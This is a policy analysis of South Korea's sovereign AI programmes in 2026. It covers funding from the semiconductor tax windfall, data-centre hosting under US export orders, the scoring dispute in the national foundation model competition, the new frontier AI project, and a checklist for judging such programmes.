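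Korea JoongAng Daily's August editorial *Don't spend all the semiconductor tax windfall* urged the government to save more of the money and limit withdrawals, as Norway does with its oil fund. The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead. The parties finally agreed to let the government use the fund's surplus to redeem bonds, and they cut the share of the fund's spending that ministers can change without parliament's approval from 30% to 20%. That improves control over the fund but doesn't protect an AI budget in a downturn. A separate account for multi-year AI spending, closed to other ministries, would protect it better.

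### Data centres in Korea

Korea also wants to host much more compute. Besides Hyundai's centre, Naver is building one in Sejong, and OpenAI is working with Samsung and SK on others. Local data centres bring construction work, tax revenue and shorter delays for users, but they don't by themselves give Korea control over the models running in them.

In June, companies that used Anthropic's models through the large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because Lutnick's order applied to the developer, not the owner of the servers. The order also covered transfers within a country to any foreign person, so running the models in Seoul would not have helped.

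| What runs in a data centre in Korea | After an American order like that of June 2026 |
|---|---|
| An American developer's closed model, on its own or rented chips | The service stops |
| An American closed model that a Korean company hosts under licence | The service probably stops, or continues without updates |
| A downloaded open model on Korean-owned chips | The service continues |
| A Korean model on Korean-owned chips | The service continues |

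In the last two cases, Korea would still eventually need new American chips. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of the world's sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. It concluded that building national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly shifts dependence to another layer of American technology.

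Hosting can also bring new obligations. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely through data centres abroad, so a Korean operator with Nvidia chips may have to turn Chinese customers away. China's draft rules would treat installing a covered Chinese model on foreign servers as an export. Automatic licences could be available when the Chinese developer owns the servers, but a Korean company that wanted to host the model itself might have to wait for permission.

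### What Korea would still have to do itself

A country that adapts open models needs its own copies of the weights, the chips to run them, and engineers who understand how such models learn. People who have only made small adjustments to other people's models may not know why one fails, or how to continue if no new version is released. This is one reason to keep some teams training models from scratch, even if they never reach the frontier. Building specialised models requires the same kind of engineers, plus organisations that can collect data from factories and test robots safely.

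A country that buys access has to practise working without it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that operators of critical services regularly test the domestic fallback by switching to it from the American model. Operators also need to control what an AI agent can reach, by giving it passwords that allow only limited access, keeping it on a separate part of the network and being able to withdraw its permissions quickly. An organisation can do this without owning a frontier model.

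Every option needs people who can measure what a model can do. Even officials who bargain with memory chips need to know how much the access they are asking for is worth. Britain has such people at its AI Security Institute. On 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint test of the model's cyber skills. K3 scored 32% on a test of writing working attacks against a web browser component, ahead of the previous best open model at 24%. The strongest closed models took full control of the target on about 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so on none. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

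The testers ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would not have seen all of that ability. Still, a government that had planned to fall back on K3 for cyber defence would have known within a week how much weaker its defenders would be.

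## Running a national programme and telling whether it works

Korea is trying several of these cheaper options but still plans to train its own models. The outcome depends on chips and money, but also on government rules about how many teams to fund, how to score them and what counts as Korean. The government has been testing such rules in the foundation model project since 2025 and has already revised several.

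### One team or several

In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research and NC AI, a games company's subsidiary. They were to share about 200 billion won ($150 million) worth of chips, data and other support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*. Kakao and KT also applied but were not chosen. Every six months the ministry would compare the teams' models, drop the weaker teams and give the rest more chips, until two remained.

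The ministry had planned to drop one team in the first round, in January 2026, but it dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It then held an extra selection to fill the gap. Motif won that selection, but the ministry cut it in August. The three remaining teams are working on their third-round models until the end of January 2027, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February, 18 months into the selection.

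The best argument for funding several teams is that officials are bad at picking the winner in advance. Motif was six months old in August 2025, and no ministry would have made it the sole national champion. A year later its model had the highest index score in the country. The competition was also cheap, since the 200 billion won for all five teams is about 4% of the state money for the frontier AI project.

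However, Ryu Je-myung, the second vice science minister, conceded in October that the competition had created a "stigma" for eliminated companies, according to Nam. Naver, the country's largest mobile platform, is the clearest case. Its removal raised doubts in the market about its AI, and in the summer it stayed out of "AI for All", the government's free public AI service. The tight timetable and low returns reportedly put Naver off, but fear of another public setback probably also played a part, as Nam (2026) suggests in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*.

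### How the scoring eliminated the benchmark leader

In the second round, benchmarks counted for 40 points, a panel of ten experts for 35 and user tests for 25. The ministry withheld the detailed scores but published them on 27 August, after Motif asked and the other teams agreed. 송's *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어* gives the full breakdown.

| Part of the score | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
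|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Korean state agency's benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users (49 people) | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Members of the public (185 people) | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif complained that the ministry's conversion of index scores into points hid the differences between the models, according to Seoul Shinmun. The arithmetic supports the complaint, because the points are close to a quarter of each model's index score and full marks would have required a score of 100. Claude Opus 5, the world's best model that month, would have earned fewer than 16 of the 25 points.

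If the ministry had instead given the best Korean model all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have finished on 78.9 and LG on 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated. If Opus 5 had been the standard for full marks, Motif would still have come last, but by less than a point. The choice of scale therefore decided which team was eliminated.

The user tests mattered just as much. Without them, Motif would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, with LG last. Motif also argued that a familiar brand might have swayed the testers, and the tests were not blind, as Kan and colleagues pointed out. With 234 testers and a final margin of 3.2 points, the lack of blinding is a serious weakness, though nobody can say how much of Motif's deficit came from its name rather than its answers.

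The expert panel looked mainly at plans for spreading the models through industry. *‘국가대표 AI’ LG·SKT·업스테이지 3파전 압축… 모티프 ‘탈락’* (유, 2026) reports that the ministry praised SK Telecom for putting its model into large commercial services, LG for its strategy of working with international organisations, and Upstage for its work with the web portal Daum and the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. A start-up with 25 employees could hardly compete on those points.

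Rewarding practical use is reasonable, because a national model that nobody uses wastes money. But the project's stated goal was 95% of the performance of leading models, and only 25 of the 100 points measured performance on an international scale. The ministry replied that it had settled the criteria with the teams over several meetings and that none had objected to the final version (최, 안 and 서, 2026, *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*). It rejected Motif's appeal in September. The ministry had followed its procedure, so Motif's better complaint was about the design of the evaluation. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, partly agreed. He said on the day of the publication that the evaluation method needed a fundamental rethink because AI now changes every three to six months.

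### What counts as homegrown

The ministry picked the original five teams partly because they planned to build their models from scratch. Strictly, building from scratch means that a developer collects its own data, designs its own model, and does all the training and tuning, according to ZDNet Korea's *[유미's 픽] "주사위는 던져졌다"…국대 AI 첫 탈락자, 1차 발표회서 판가름?*. In practice, the project required teams to train their own weights but let them borrow published designs.

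A dispute broke out around the turn of the year, when outside developers examined the first models. The vision encoder in Naver's model, which turns a picture into numbers the language model can use, had weights taken almost unchanged from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver answered that the encoder was replaceable and that it had trained the core of the model itself. Upstage was accused of deriving its model from one of Z.ai's, and rebutted the claim by showing its training records in public. In January the ministry dropped Naver because it doubted the model's independence, not its ability.

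Requiring models to be trained from scratch keeps training skills in the country and can give the government more control over the resulting models. An industry source told ZDNet Korea that K-EXAONE's wholly Korean design and weights made it suitable for defence, diplomacy and government networks. The rule is fairly easy to enforce, because weights trained from different random starting values will not match by accident.

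Still, the rule covers some kinds of dependence but not others. The ministry excluded Naver for reusing a foreign image encoder, then admitted Motif, which took most of its pre-training text from Nvidia. Foreign data can shape a model's behaviour at least as much as a foreign encoder can. All the teams also trained on American chips. The rule also prevents a team from starting with a model far larger than it could train, such as Kimi K3, which has about nine times as many parameters as Motif 3.

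Which components should be Korean depends on what the government wants to achieve. If it wants a fallback in case access to foreign models is cut off, a borrowed component does little harm, because downloaded weights keep working. If it wants to keep the skill of training large models in the country, the main language model has to be Korean, but the image encoder hardly matters. If it wants to guard against hidden flaws, it needs to inspect the data as well as the weights. The ministry could have made the teams list every foreign component and replace the important ones by a fixed date, which would probably have kept Naver in the competition.

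### How many chips each team gets

In the first round, the judges compared teams that had worked under unequal conditions. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud had won contracts to rent GPUs to the state for the other teams, so they received none themselves that year. SK Telecom supplied 1,024 of Nvidia's B200s to Upstage and LG, while Naver supplied 1,024 of the older H200s to NC AI. The chips arrived at different times, and Upstage had about two months with 504 B200s before it had to present a model.

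The ministry later standardised the allocation at about 768 B200s per team in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 in the second half. Renting 1,000 for six months costs around 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, or 120 billion won for all three, according to 유.

If one team had all 3,000 chips, the ratio of the leaders' spending to its own would be a third as high. By the lag formula, that team would be about three months closer to the frontier if software improves tenfold a year, and nearly six months closer if software improves only twofold. These figures give a rough idea of how much time Korea loses by making three attempts instead of one.

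Ryu defends the new frontier project by arguing that Korea must concentrate its chips. He says companies and experts agreed when the ministry consulted them (안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). The companies obviously stood to gain from a bigger programme, but they may still be right.

But most of the gain would come from buying more chips. The planned 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs are equivalent to about 40,000 B200s, or 40 times what one team has now. Three teams sharing them equally would each have 13 times their present allocation. Korea could also let several teams run experiments on the new cluster for some months, then give the best team most of the machine for the final run. That would keep some of the benefit of competition, but work on the big model would start later.

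### The change of course in 2026

The ministry dates its rethink to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Ryu told ZDNet Korea that officials then consulted companies and experts until mid-June and concluded that the foundation model project was too small to respond. An opposition lawmaker says the ministry had already sent a draft budget for the frontier project to the finance authorities on 29 May. If so, the organisers already doubted the format of the round that the teams spent the summer preparing for.

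The public learned of the change gradually. In late September, *국가대표 AI 경쟁 판 바뀐다… ‘프런티어 AI’ 프로젝트로 전환 검토* (조, 2026) reported that the ministry was considering a single company in which several firms would build one model together. The article cited slow staged evaluations and thinly spread chips as reasons, and mentioned speculation that the row over Motif had also contributed. Ryu held a press conference on 2 October to explain the plan, but reporters were left so unsure whether the older project would survive that the ministry issued a clarification that night.

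Korea now has two separate programmes. The foundation model project will choose its two finalists in February and support them until the end of 2027, with more emphasis on models for particular industries. The frontier AI project has the 4.7 trillion won and an open tender. Ryu wanted to open the tender as soon as the National Assembly approved the budget, which it did on 2 December, and to choose the winner as early as February. According to The Standard, single companies, consortiums and special purpose vehicles can all apply.

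The state will buy shares this time instead of giving grants. Bae told the National Assembly in October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier project to the two finalists. But each would have received at least 10,000 GPUs instead of about 1,000, and he expected accusations of favouritism, according to 서. The ministry therefore decided to hold a new tender and invest through equity. The money will come from the Future Fund, whose growth account can make loans and buy shares, as 이 (2026) explains in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*.

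The ministry says it chose equity because the public would share in any profit. The state could also vote as a shareholder. It would own half of a new joint company if companies match its money won for won, but less than a third if they put in the 11 trillion won that opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha described.

But equity doesn't remove the favouritism problem, since one group will still receive nearly all the money. It also takes longer, because the state-owned Korea Development Bank has to review the investment, and Ryu expects that to take considerable time. If the project fails, the state will own part of a company whose main asset is ageing chips.

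One way to organise this is through a special purpose company, which several owners set up for a single project. It could hold the chips and the model while its members supply engineers. The ministry has not decided whether to create one, which firm would lead it, or whether foreigners could invest. The history of the Europa rocket suggests that the lead firm matters more than the legal form. A joint company would repeat Europa's mistake if SK, LG and several start-ups each controlled a piece of the model.

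### The critics and the ministers' replies

The government has yet to tell private investors what they would get for their money. In October, 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that the ministry had announced the sum without the selection criteria or the form of support. A Korean model would also have to compete with models that can be downloaded for free, and the market Mistral has found as a reliable supplier is modest for a project trying to raise several trillion won. Park worried that the government would press companies to contribute.

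Other critics think the two programmes duplicate each other. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to consider upgrading existing models and to avoid buying the same data twice, as Lee (2026) reports in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Bae replies that the tracks serve different needs, because industry does not always need a huge model. He has a point about cost, since 1,000 GPUs for each of the two finalists throughout 2027 would cost about 160 billion won at the 2026 rent, a little over 3% of the frontier project's state money. Splitting staff would be a bigger problem, because Korea has few engineers who have trained a large model and the finalists may have to divide theirs between the two programmes.

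The timing makes this harder. The frontier tender is due to open while the three teams are still finishing their third-round models, and one of the project's expert judges told 이 that this was bound to confuse them. Ryu said in October that he had not decided what advantage the finalists would have in the tender. By November the plan was to offer the finalists a place in the frontier project first, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. Companies would want that plan in writing before deciding whether to bid or whom to join.

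The most common complaint is that the goal keeps changing. Ryu answers that from the start he called the project a game with a moving target, and that the government must explain any change of policy but cannot stop AI from moving faster than expected. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, disagreed, writing that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began and that "what was lacking was our strategy" (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

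Ryu is right that the target has to move, because a fixed score would soon be useless. But a government can say in advance that the target will follow the best open model and still keep the scoring, the number of winners and their reward unchanged until the contest is over. Korea changed the scoring between rounds and put the reward in doubt before the last round.

Descriptions of the frontier project's goal still differ. Ryu calls parity with the richest American companies unrealistic but thinks Korea can come close to the top Chinese open models. In the same week, Electronic Times' *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다* (2026) described the aim as surpassing the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Choi's objection applies to both goals, because the frontier will have moved by next year.

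### A checklist for judging a programme

A legislator or auditor can judge a programme like this without knowing how to train a model. Seven checks cover most of what can go wrong.

| Check | What would pass |
|---|---|
| Target tied to a date | A named index, a deadline, and a rule for choosing the model to beat |
| Independent tests | Outsiders choose and run the tests, some questions stay private, and users don't know whose model they are trying |
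| Lag in months | The same calculation every quarter, with the gap in points beside it |
| Private money paid in | Cash in the project's account, excluding pledges, discounts and money from state funds |
| Staff kept | The share of the people who trained the last model who still work for a Korean developer a year later |
| Real users | People who choose the model over alternatives and still use it three months later |
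| Rule for stopping | Conditions written before the money goes out, and a plan for the chips |

As of December 2026, Korea has no target with a deadline for the frontier project. The older project's target is 95% of the performance of the best model released in the previous six months, which rises as the frontier advances but doesn't specify an index. Ryu calls it vague and says he is working with experts on something more concrete. He could require, for example, that on 31 December 2028 the Korean model score at least as high as the best open-weight model available six months earlier. The date is late because some of the chips may not be running before then.

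Testing is partly independent. Artificial Analysis supplied a quarter of the second-round score, a state agency supplied another 15%, and panels the ministry organised provided the rest. In October officials were still negotiating the third-round criteria with the teams, and Ryu planned to have each company confirm in writing that it understood them. The written confirmation should prevent some arguments afterwards, but contestants shouldn't have much say over how the judges score them.

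LG's latest results show why outside tests are necessary. LG measured K-EXAONE 2.5's improvement on AutomationBench itself, reporting a rise from 16.9 to 74.6 in eight weeks. The model still trailed GLM-5.3 on three of the four agent tests that LG published, and LG released no Korean-language score. The new version also supports only two languages, down from ten. An outside tester might confirm all of LG's figures, but would probably also include some less favourable ones.

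The ministry reports world rankings and index scores, which give little indication of how many months Korean models trail the leader. The August scores put Motif 3 about six months behind and K-EXAONE 2.0 ten or eleven. The next fair comparison will be possible with the third-round models in February, if someone tests them all on the same version of the index as the leading models. Quarterly estimates of the gap in months would have shown by the spring of 2026 whether the teams were catching up.

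No company has yet paid anything into the frontier project, because the ministry has not chosen one. The figure to watch after February is cash received, but money from the public growth fund could make it misleading. The fund gave AI-related companies more than 8 trillion won of investment and other financing by November 2026 and plans over 10 trillion for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026). That is more than the whole state contribution to the frontier project. If the fund bought shares in the winning company and the ministry counted that investment as private money, the state would be partly matching its own contribution.

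There is little public evidence on staff. An industry official told Nam that the foundation model project had enlarged the pool of skilled people, and Motif had as many people developing models in November as it had during the competition. It is unclear whether the larger companies have kept their staff. A team that loses its best five engineers to an American developer after a successful run has lost much of what the state paid for, and benchmarks would not show the loss until the team's next model.

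The three AI for All services, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, open on 15 December, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026), so evidence on users will start to arrive soon. Báo Mới's *Dự án 'AI toàn dân'*, citing the Yonhap news agency, reports that the developers hope for 5 million monthly users and that Kakao has promised 10 million by 2027 and 30 million by 2030. About 23 million Koreans have used generative AI, 21 million of them on free basic versions, so the services have a potential audience.

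Those totals may include use of foreign models, because the operators of AI for All have to use Korean models for at least half of their services but not all of them. They also don't show whether anyone would buy the service, which is free because the state pays for it. The number of requests each model handles would be more useful, especially as both SK Telecom and KT plan to use Motif 3, the model the judges ranked last. If their customers come back to it, the August user test will look worse than it does now. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026) reports that Korean companies and academics want the government to go further and become the first big buyer of domestic AI. Such purchases would help developers, but an auditor should count them separately from purchases by customers who had a choice.

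Korea is furthest from passing the last check. The foundation model project has rules for dropping teams and an end date, but the government has not published any condition under which it would give up on the frontier project. Bae has told the Assembly that the project must succeed because failure could hurt the whole economy, so he is unlikely to write such a condition himself. Ryu has come closer, saying that he wants to define a result the public would agree was worth the money. The Assembly could ask him to also publish how many months of lag, or how little private money, would mean that the project was not worth it.

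It would also need better documents than it has. Bae admitted that the ministry took no minutes at some of the meetings that shaped the project. The finance authorities opposed giving the Assembly the draft budget, though Bae offered to let Park's office read it.

Once the state has bought the GPUs, ending the project would recover little of their cost. The ministry could therefore order them in two batches and make the second depend on the first model's results, though this might delay the larger cluster by several months. The chips would still be useful if the project ended early. The official estimate for AI for All is that a twentieth of the planned cluster could serve 10 million users a day, so the full cluster could run downloaded models for ministries, hospitals and schools for years.

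The government should settle this before funding tightens. The tax windfall is at risk from 2029, so the frontier project may have to show its first results just as the fund that pays for it stops growing.
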